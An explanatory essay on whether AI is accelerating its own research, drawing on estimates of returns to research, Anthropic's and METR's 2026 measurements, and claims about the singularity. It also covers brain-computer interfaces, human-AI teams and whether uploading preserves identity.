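Most published estimates are above one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on a study that found returns of about 1.25 in areas such as computer vision and computer chess. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% ranges are wide, and two of the three extend below one, to 0.73 and 0.38.

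Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They start from a recent estimate that better software is halving the computing needed to train a model every 4.5 months.

Their calculation uses a more general formula than the one above, in which doubling the number of researchers need not double the speed of research. The averages imply that doubling the researchers multiplies the speed by about 2.6. This is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate one another's work, as Chan and colleagues point out. If doubling the researchers only doubled the speed and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would still happen, but it would take about 23 months instead of 17. This assumption therefore matters less than the value of *r*.

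The data behind *r* are a bigger problem. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale. The estimates may therefore count some hardware gains as software gains, which would make *r* too high. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting paper authors, which could bias the result either way. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low. An average value of 1.4 is a reasonable guess, but 0.9 is also consistent with these data.

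### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up the work of a company that uses it. The best evidence therefore comes from inside those companies, which have an interest in how the evidence looks.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

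By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely by itself.

This is a very fast rise, even allowing for Claude having graded itself. But the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the tasks Claude led had once taken 26% of the time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The index also can't show whether Claude led the most important tasks.

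Counts of code raise a similar problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, used economic models to estimate what this implies about research. If a line of code is worth as much as before, all the models it tried suggest that the average researcher's output has more than doubled. In one standard model, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding would now produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much. That is a big assumption about the value of code, since AI can easily write more lines than a task needs.

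Making researchers faster may not speed up progress much, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI would have to make researchers about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's model suggests about eight times, while Anthropic thought it would take about a fortyfold gain, roughly ten times what it had observed. Because these estimates differ so much, it is better to measure the pace of progress directly than to infer it from productivity figures.

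### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. They focused on an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

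METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of this acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.2 without AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

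The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while research often involves working out what the task is.

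METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for runaway self-improvement.

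Still, Anthropic's own figures are close to METR's. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in a public document in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

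### An earlier acceleration

AI progress had sped up once before, and AI systems doing research can't have been the reason. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes a month earlier, which is not enough to run a research programme.

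A new method that people invent can therefore nearly double the pace without starting a runaway. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the acceleration it found at Anthropic comes on top of most of this earlier speedup. But Epoch AI cautions that its evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics. Progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

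### Who says the singularity has begun

Several technology executives have claimed more than these measurements show. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Musk said in January that it had begun, and Altman agreed in July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun this year. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was a little more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

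Clark used Vinge's definition of the singularity, the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace people struggle to keep up with. The Collisons admitted the word is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", and the signs Stripe sees are economic. The number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service has more than doubled, and new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year. Musk, Altman and Hassabis didn't define the word in the remarks Kahn quotes.

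Most people on this list seem to mean fast change driven by AI. This is at least half of Vinge's sense, since he also required superhuman intelligence. It is not Kurzweil's latest sense, since none of them says that people have merged with AI.

Clark's statement also doesn't imply that an intelligence explosion is under way. In their paper, published a month before his speech, Clark, Chan and their co-authors wrote that the gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed to trigger one. The two views are consistent, because science can move too fast for people to follow even if AI isn't improving itself in a runaway process.

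The best example of what he means is mathematics, where AI already produces results faster than people can understand them. In October OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. Stripe's figures are weaker evidence. An analysis of census data found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 but little change in the formation of larger ones, which suggests that AI is making it easier to run a business alone.

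People still play a part, even in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that a threshold has "clearly been crossed". It says this is not yet a post-human singularity because researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

### A faster pace or a runaway?

Suppose AI agents doubled the amount of research at Anthropic and then stopped getting better at it. Progress would roughly double in speed, then later slow again as ideas became harder to find. For the first year, this would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but one change of pace is too little evidence for a confident extrapolation.

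A group's combined growth rate can also rise when none of its members is growing faster. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. METR's study avoids this problem because it follows a single company.

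Runaway self-improvement would also need a great many experiments, which use computing power. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. METR found that faster growth in computing didn't cause the acceleration, but this doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout.

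Training time is another constraint, since a run for a leading model can last three months or more. If efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months and *r* is 1.5, the third doubling after full automation would take less than three months, so companies would need to improve models without retraining them from scratch, which they can already do to some extent. Human approval could also slow research. In Luuk's simulations of digital research, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when a tenth of the steps needed slow authorisation.

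AI may also lack judgement about what to try next, though this objection is getting weaker. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

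*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would at least allow better estimates of *r*.

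The most direct test would be to time successive doublings of software efficiency while holding computing power fixed and letting AI do all the research. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the doubling that began about eleven months into the test would take a little over two months with an *r* of 1.5, but about eight months with an *r* of 0.7. At full scale, this test can't start until AI no longer needs human researchers, so the result would come rather late. A company could try it now on a small model, with a fixed set of chips and AI agents that repeatedly improve how the model learns. Shrinking doubling times would be much better evidence of a runaway than any figure published so far, although improvements that work on a small model sometimes fail on a large one.

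## Can people keep up by connecting their brains to computers?

Brain-computer interfaces now let some paralysed people move a cursor at least as fast as a healthy person can, or produce words at about half the speed of ordinary speech. They are much less capable of sending information into the brain, and none has yet put an idea there. Faster devices might not help much, because people seem to handle only about 10 bits of information a second when they think and act deliberately. Even with a perfect connection, it is unclear what a brain could add to a machine that thinks better and faster.

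### How to read a neuron

When a neuron fires, it produces a voltage pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which a nearby electrode can detect. Software counts the pulses from each electrode many times a second. Trained on the user's earlier attempts at movement, it uses the pattern of counts to estimate where the user is trying to move a cursor. In a speech implant, the software estimates which sounds the user is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words. Electrodes can also make nearby neurons fire by passing a small current.

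Electrodes give the clearest signal, but a surgeon has to put them in, and they reach very little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph is developing a rival method, but if anything its estimate favors electrodes, because 0.001% of the brain's 86 billion neurons is 860,000, and each electrode would have to pick up about 860 of them.

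Aleph uses ultrasound to read neurons indirectly. Active neurons receive more blood, so the company sends sound waves through the skull, records how they scatter off red blood cells, and maps blood flow in points less than a millimetre across. In June 2026 it published what it believes is the most detailed image of the vessels in a living human brain. This shows that ultrasound can image vessels through an intact skull, but the best readings of brain activity have come from subjects with part of the skull removed. Blood flow also takes a few seconds to respond to neurons, which would slow communication. Focused ultrasound can also stimulate neurons, probably by pressing on them.

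Magnetic nanoparticles are the method closest to Kurzweil's nanobots, and in September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that is developing them. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), users would inhale the particles like an allergy spray and wear a cap containing magnetic coils. In one common design for such particles, a magnetic field changes the shape of the core, which strains the shell and creates a small electric field that can make nearby neurons fire. Reading neurons reverses this process and is much harder, because the cap has to detect a tiny magnetic change from outside the head.

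### What the devices can do so far

| Device | Method | People | Channels | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, cursor | Electrodes | A dozen or more across its trials | 1,024 | 11.32 bits per second | Clinical trial |
| Neuralink, speech | Electrodes | About 6 planned; result from 1 | 1,024 | 75 words a minute, 5.8% wrong | Early clinical trial |
| UC Davis, speech | Electrodes | 1 | 256 | 99% accuracy, over 3,800 hours of use | Clinical trial, used at home |
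| UCSF, speech (2023) | Electrodes on the brain's surface | 1 | 253 | 78 words a minute | Clinical trial |
| Stanford, speech (2023) | Electrodes | 1 | 256 | 62 words a minute, 23.8% wrong | Clinical trial |
| Meta, typing | Magnetic scanner | 9 | – | 39% of words wrong | Laboratory |
| Merge Labs | Ultrasound | None reported | – | None reported | Research |
| Subsense | Nanoparticles | None | – | None in people | Some experiments on mice |

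Neuralink set its cursor record in October 2026, according to *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov, 2026). The company had trained a model on 50,000 hours of brain signals, which made calibration several times faster (Jin, 2026, *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*). *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured an ordinary mouse at about 5 to 6 bits a second and a non-surgical interface at less than 0.5. The tests may count bits differently, so the implant isn't necessarily twice as fast as a mouse, but its speed is clearly in the same range.

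The result for speech is less certain. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), the speed of 75 words a minute comes from one participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, in the first week of use. Neuralink hasn't disclosed whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether it chose the sentences in advance. The trial's main purpose is to count harm from the device or the surgery over twelve months. Quintet's *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (2026) describes a company video of another participant, Terry, the third in the trial.

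UC Davis has better evidence that people can use a speech implant in daily life. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) reports that a man with ALS used one at home for 19 months and produced more than 180,000 sentences, averaging more than six hours of use and about 300 sentences a day. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he works full time and no longer needs researchers to help him use it.

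Healthy people have much less reason to accept an implant. Inside BCI's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels predicts non-invasive brain interfaces in daily life* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of adults in 17 markets, in which one in five said they would consider one, but only 11% did in the United States and Britain. Merge Labs has therefore raised $252 million to explore using ultrasound instead. Meta's researchers used a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields to identify words that volunteers were typing on a keyboard. The volunteers had to keep still in a shielded room, and after about ten hours of recordings per person, the software still got 39% of the words wrong.

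Nearly all these results concern getting information out of the brain, but keeping up with AI also requires getting information in. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a trial of artificial vision as "upcoming", and the company has so far put its visual implant in a blind cat. Earlier implants in the eye sent camera images to blind people's surviving nerve cells, but all of these people remained legally blind.

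### How far away are nanobots?

In 2003 Kurzweil called nanobots "a significant improvement" on surgical implants (quoted in Subsense, 2026). The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of his 2024 book, calls the method "yet-to-be-invented". The table lists what his nanobots would have to do alongside what exists now.

| Step | Nearest existing technology | Working nanobot prototype? |
|---|---|---|
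| Travel through the brain's capillaries and stay there safely | Particles that an outside magnet controls | No |
| Exchange signals with neurons across the neocortex | About 1,000 electrodes in a small area | No |
| Communicate wirelessly with outside computers | Neuralink's implant, which is about the size of a coin | No |
| Join the neocortex to artificial layers that think with it | None | No |

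The second step could be slow, judging by the growth in electrode counts. The first user of the BrainGate implant had 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first user had 1,024 twenty years later, so the number doubled about every six years. Suppose a merger needs electrodes for 1% of the neocortex's 16 billion neurons, with one electrode per neuron. That is 160 million electrodes, or 17 more doublings, which would take about a century at the same pace. To reach 160 million by 2045, the number would have to double every 13 months.

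This is a rough guide at best, because the trend is based on only two implants and the 1% is a guess. Kurzweil could also reply that the trend reflects the limits of surgery, and that a factory able to make one working nanobot could soon make billions, though this argument depends on first building a working nanobot.

The fourth step requires knowledge as well as engineering. A piece in *The American Scholar* expresses doubt that brains could make sense of signals from AI systems that process information so differently. People's brains also differ from one another. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. To send somebody the idea of a penguin, a device would have to learn that person's version of it.

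On the other hand, brains can learn to use very strange inputs. Blind people have learned to see, in a limited way, through a camera that projected its image onto the skin of their backs. This is some of the best evidence for Kurzweil's view, because the users' brains learned to interpret the images through training, without anyone having to work out the brain's code first.

The need for training would also limit the instant learning some enthusiasts expect. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a pianist's skill depends on her own hands, hearing and habits of correcting errors, so copying her cortical activity into someone else wouldn't make him a pianist. An implant might help him learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into a brain.

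### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the connection isn't what slows people down. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A good typist can type 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

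Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason. In blindfold contests, a player studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, with hardly any movement. Memory champions, video-game players and people in laboratory tests mostly fall between 5 and 20 bits a second. By contrast, the light-sensitive cones of one eye can take in 1.6 billion bits a second, and a typical American home's download speed is 262 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024).

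Zheng and Meister apply this to Musk's complaint that fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. They call the belief that thoughts run much faster than a person can express them "the Musk illusion." People could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they were thinking them all. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead. On their scale, the 75 words a minute from Neuralink's speech implant come to about 6 bits a second. Vinge thought in 1993 that a link of even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, but that rate is ten times what Zheng and Meister think anybody could use.

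One objection is that the estimates behind "about 10" bits a second vary widely. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, although they also calculate 13 for a talk in English. Much of the difference comes from how researchers count. The figure of 13 allows for everything that makes English predictable, while 39 measures the information in each syllable given only the one before it.

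The number also leaves out most of what a nervous system does. According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which engages most neurons. Angle estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that posture alone takes about 465 bits a second. Angle runs an implant company, Paradromics, but his point is sound, and it matters for controlling a robotic body. It matters less for keeping up with AI, because following an argument or choosing a plan is deliberate.

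Jiang raises an objection that is harder for Zheng and Meister to answer. They rely entirely on measurements of behaviour, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thoughts that never affects behaviour. Nobody has measured such a stream. Evidence from cubing makes it less likely, since players tend to spend about as long memorising the cube as solving it, but even that test requires them to act on what they remember.

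More electrodes can still be useful. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* argues that a device may need to record a vast amount of noisy activity to recover a few bits of intention reliably. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but Jiang, who has none, argues the same. Better recordings can bring a paralysed person up to normal speed. Going far beyond that would require the brain itself to form intentions faster, and Scientific American quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's suspicion that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

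### How long does a long answer take?

A 2,000-word answer from an AI has about 10,000 characters, or about 10,000 bits at one bit per character. At 10 bits a second, a person needs about 17 minutes to absorb it. Adults typically read non-fiction at 238 words a minute, and at that speed the answer would take just over eight minutes to read. An AI that writes 100 words a second produces the answer in 20 seconds.

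A reader can easily manage one such answer. But somebody directing a hundred AI agents, each producing one an hour, would need almost 28 hours to absorb an hour's work. An interface that raised the limit tenfold would cut this to less than three hours, which is still too long to keep up. The person would have to rely on summaries, as the head of any large organisation does, and could read those without an implant.

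Kurzweil could reply that the artificial layers of a merged mind would absorb the information. Zheng and Meister's limit of 10 bits per second applies to the brain, and they don't claim that artificial neurons would share it. This is his best answer, but he would have to give up on making the brain faster. The artificial layers might understand a hundred answers at once, but the biological part would still receive the equivalent of a summary.

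### What became of the chess teams

It is still unclear what the biological part would contribute. Vinge's proposed chess teams, which pair a person with a program, could test this. In 1993 programs could already beat almost everybody, and he wondered whether a person could use one to play even better. More generally, he wanted users to guide programs instead of treating them as oracles.

Tournaments later admitted such teams. The first, according to *The Rise and Fall*, was held in León, Spain, in 1998, where Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov each used the program Fritz 5 and drew 3–3. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, and he thought the program had cancelled his advantage in calculation. From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs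 with three ordinary computers won the first, against teams that included grandmasters. They were better at managing their programs, comparing the programs' suggestions and deciding which positions to examine more deeply.

For some years this seemed to prove Vinge right. Then the programs improved by hundreds of rating points, while people stayed much the same. The best programs now play so well that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. Correspondence chess still allows players to use programs, and nearly all top-level games end in draws.

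A simple calculation shows how a useful partner can become a burden without getting any worse. Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*. Its human partner catches and corrects a share *s* of its mistakes, but wrongly overrules a share *f* of its right answers. The team is then right with probability

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

Take a person who corrects half the mistakes and overrules 5% of the right answers.

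| AI alone | AI with the person | Effect of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% right | 72.5% right | +22.5 points |
| 90% right | 90.5% right | +0.5 points |
| 99% right | 94.6% right | −4.4 points |

The person helps until the AI is right about 91% of the time. After that, it is best for the person to interfere less often. The person's usefulness would probably decline more steeply in practice, because a better AI's remaining mistakes tend to be harder to spot. The person already sees every answer, so a brain interface would change the result only if it improved their judgement.

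### When AI is the stronger partner

Experiments outside chess found much the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI helped when people were the stronger partner, but adding people made the result worse when AI was stronger. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

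Most of these experiments used AI systems far weaker than today's. But if the pattern holds, people will be able to help with fewer and fewer tasks as AI improves.

Two later trials in medicine fit this, although they also used models that are now old. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, and about the same as GPT-4 by itself.

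*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) asked almost 1,300 people to work out what might be wrong with a patient described in a written scenario. When the AI models received the whole scenario, they identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a group without them. Some users left out important symptoms, and some ignored correct suggestions. A faster connection between brain and computer wouldn't have told them which symptoms were important, though an AI that asked better questions might have.

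Other evidence is more favorable to people. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble who were developing product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two without it, but pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding idea, so a second person still added something. Because the study didn't test AI working alone, it can't show whether the first person added anything.

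### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

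So a person's judgement mattered early on, when there were many possible approaches, and much less once the work had a clear direction. This resembles freestyle chess in 2005 more than chess today. But nobody has published a comparison with Claude trying the same problem without guidance, so we can't tell how much the guidance helped. Alpöge is also an expert, and most people couldn't have given that guidance.

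People weren't essential for checking the proof line by line either. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. If each line carries 50 bits, a person absorbing 10 bits a second would need 2.7 years without sleep to take in all 850 million bits. Five days later a version of 76,000 lines appeared, which would take about 106 hours at the same rate, or two and a half working weeks. Shortening the proof therefore saved human readers more time than a brain interface a hundred times faster could have.

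Alpöge's guidance, meanwhile, didn't need a brain-computer interface. Specifying one approach out of a thousand takes only 10 bits, though knowing which one to choose is hard.

### Part of the mind, or its client?

If AI eventually chooses better than any mathematician, the best argument for merging with it is that people could still supply goals and values. A machine can work out how to build a city on Mars, but whether people should live there depends partly on what they want, and they have a claim to decide this even if the machine could predict their answer. People could also supply legitimacy. A court's verdict binds because the court has authority, and a program wouldn't become a judge by guessing verdicts more accurately.

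Ten bits a second is plenty for supplying goals. Picking one of a thousand plans every minute uses less than 2% of that capacity. Supplying goals is the best reason to include people, but they can do it by speaking or typing, so it gives them little reason to get an implant.

Users also need time to authorise what an interface does on their behalf. Jiang argues that activity in the brain counts as a person's own expression only once that person has recognised, confirmed and authorised it. A word can be active in the brain because someone is about to say it, is reading it, or has just decided not to say it. An interface that acted on such signals without waiting for confirmation would be faster, but its output would no longer clearly be the user's decision. A person who approves a hundred plans without time to understand them gives little more than formal approval.

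Supplying goals doesn't by itself make somebody part of a superintelligence, though. An architect's client decides what sort of house to build, but the architect can think just as well if the client leaves. Similarly, a machine could think just as well without the people who only set its goals, even if their brains were connected to it.

The strongest counterargument is an analogy with the brain. The regions that produce hunger and fear don't solve equations, but they are plainly part of a person's mind because they continually affect what the rest of it notices, remembers and pursues. Someone joined to a machine might play the same role if their likes and dislikes shaped its reasoning throughout, not just its initial instructions.

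The difference in speed makes this difficult. A person who handles 10 bits a second can answer at most ten yes-or-no questions each second, while a fast machine might have millions to answer. The machine would have to answer nearly all of them itself, probably by using a model of what the person would have wanted. It would then be acting on a copy of the person's values, and the person's role would mainly be to correct it.

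## Would the merged or copied person still be you?

A superintelligence made from people would include them only if they survived the process. They would not survive if the result had no experiences, or if it was conscious but was a new person who remembered their lives and sincerely believed he had lived them. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, separates these problems with the example of a twin who matches you molecule for molecule. The twin is conscious exactly as you are, but you would still be dead if somebody killed you and spared the twin.

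### The pattern in the stream

Kurzweil's answer is patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. In an essay that appeared in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002) and again in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a selection of his writings, he says that the particles in his body and brain are completely different from those of a few weeks ago. Only their arrangement persists, much as water rushing past rocks keeps its shape while its molecules change. If he can survive this turnover, he should also survive having his neurons replaced one at a time with devices that do the same work.

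Kurzweil is more troubled by this question than this summary suggests. He imagines being scanned and copied in his sleep, then told in the morning that nobody needs his old body any more. He would object, so the copy can't be him, and destroying the original would be the end of him even if no one else noticed. But gradual replacement has the same outcome, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so he concludes that it "also means the end of me". Since natural processes are already gradually replacing him, he wonders whether somebody else is constantly taking his place, and he leaves the question open.

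His argument therefore implies that a person survives both an ordinary month and gradual replacement, or survives neither. Most people will conclude that they survive both, because they are surer of having lived through last month than of any theory.

The comparison shows only that people survive getting new atoms, not that they would survive getting a new kind of part. The body replaces one carbon atom with another inside a cell that goes on living, and it doesn't even replace all its atoms, since neurons keep most of the atoms in their DNA for life.

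### Moravec's surgeon

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, describes how such a replacement might go:

1. The patient lies awake with a numbed skull. A robot surgeon places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain and records the chemistry and signals of the top few millimetres.
2. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer, runs it on a computer beside the table and gives it the same inputs as the tissue. It then adjusts the program until the outputs match almost perfectly.
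3. The patient presses a button, and electrodes in the hand substitute the program's output for the tissue's. Releasing the button restores the original.
4. Once the patient is satisfied that nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue, which no longer affects anything.
5. The hand sinks deeper and repeats the process until the skull is empty. The surgeon then lifts it out, the old body dies, and the program gets a new one.

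According to Moravec, the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought. Afterwards the patient can turn up a speed control and think a thousand times faster.

*Information Technology Symposium* (2000) describes an experiment that replaced some of the neurons in a living network with artificial ones. This is something like a first step, but it is a very long way from replacing a whole brain. The philosophical questions don't depend on when surgeons could do that.

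### Would anyone be there?

The philosopher John Searle thought Moravec's patient would end up as a program with no experiences. He reviewed Kurzweil's 1999 book in The New York Review of Books and accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. A perfect computer model of the stomach can't digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to think a model of the brain would be conscious. Kurzweil had predicted machines will say they are conscious and people will come to believe them. Searle replied that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious".

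In Searle's thought experiment, a man who has never heard of chess sits in a room and receives slips of paper covered in symbols. He looks up the symbols in a rule book and passes other symbols out. The symbols stand for positions and moves, and the rules are so good that he wins, but he understands nothing about chess. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

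In a reply quoted in a mailing-list post by Angelica (2001), Kurzweil said the same argument would show that the human brain understands nothing. Neurons follow the laws of chemistry without understanding, just as the man follows his book. If a brain can understand chess when none of its neurons does, perhaps the whole room can too.

Searle accepted that artificial hardware could, in principle, cause consciousness through a different chemistry, just as an artificial heart can pump blood. But the hardware would have to reproduce whatever the brain does to cause consciousness, and he thought that computation alone couldn't do this. Gradual replacement might therefore work with the right hardware, but anyone who relied on this argument would have to give up Kurzweil's claim that people are software.

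Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue the opposite. If each new part affects its neighbours exactly as the old one did, the patient goes on behaving and talking as before. The patient's consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would end a full mental life. If it faded, a patient halfway through might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe, so he thinks consciousness would stay.

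He also answers the pizza example by pointing out that a simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because being a computer depends only on how the parts work together. The pizza example works only if consciousness is like digestion, but consciousness might be like computing instead.

The button in Moravec's procedure can't show whether an experience has disappeared. If the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, the patient will report no difference either way. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares this danger to Alzheimer's disease. Patients tend to notice that they have lost a skill only when they fail at something they used to do. A person whose implants performed every task would never get that warning.

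Agar shows that an unnoticed loss is possible, but Chalmers has the better argument. If all experience could disappear without changing what people say about it, their words would be poor evidence that they have experiences. However, Chalmers assumes that a computer can imitate each part of the brain perfectly, which nobody has shown.

Agar asks whether the speed control could make all thought unconscious by running it fast enough, since the brain's fastest work, such as calculating where a tennis ball will land, is already unconscious. If everything sped up equally, conscious thoughts would still be just as slow relative to unconscious ones. They would become unconscious only if consciousness had an absolute speed limit, and nobody knows whether it has one.

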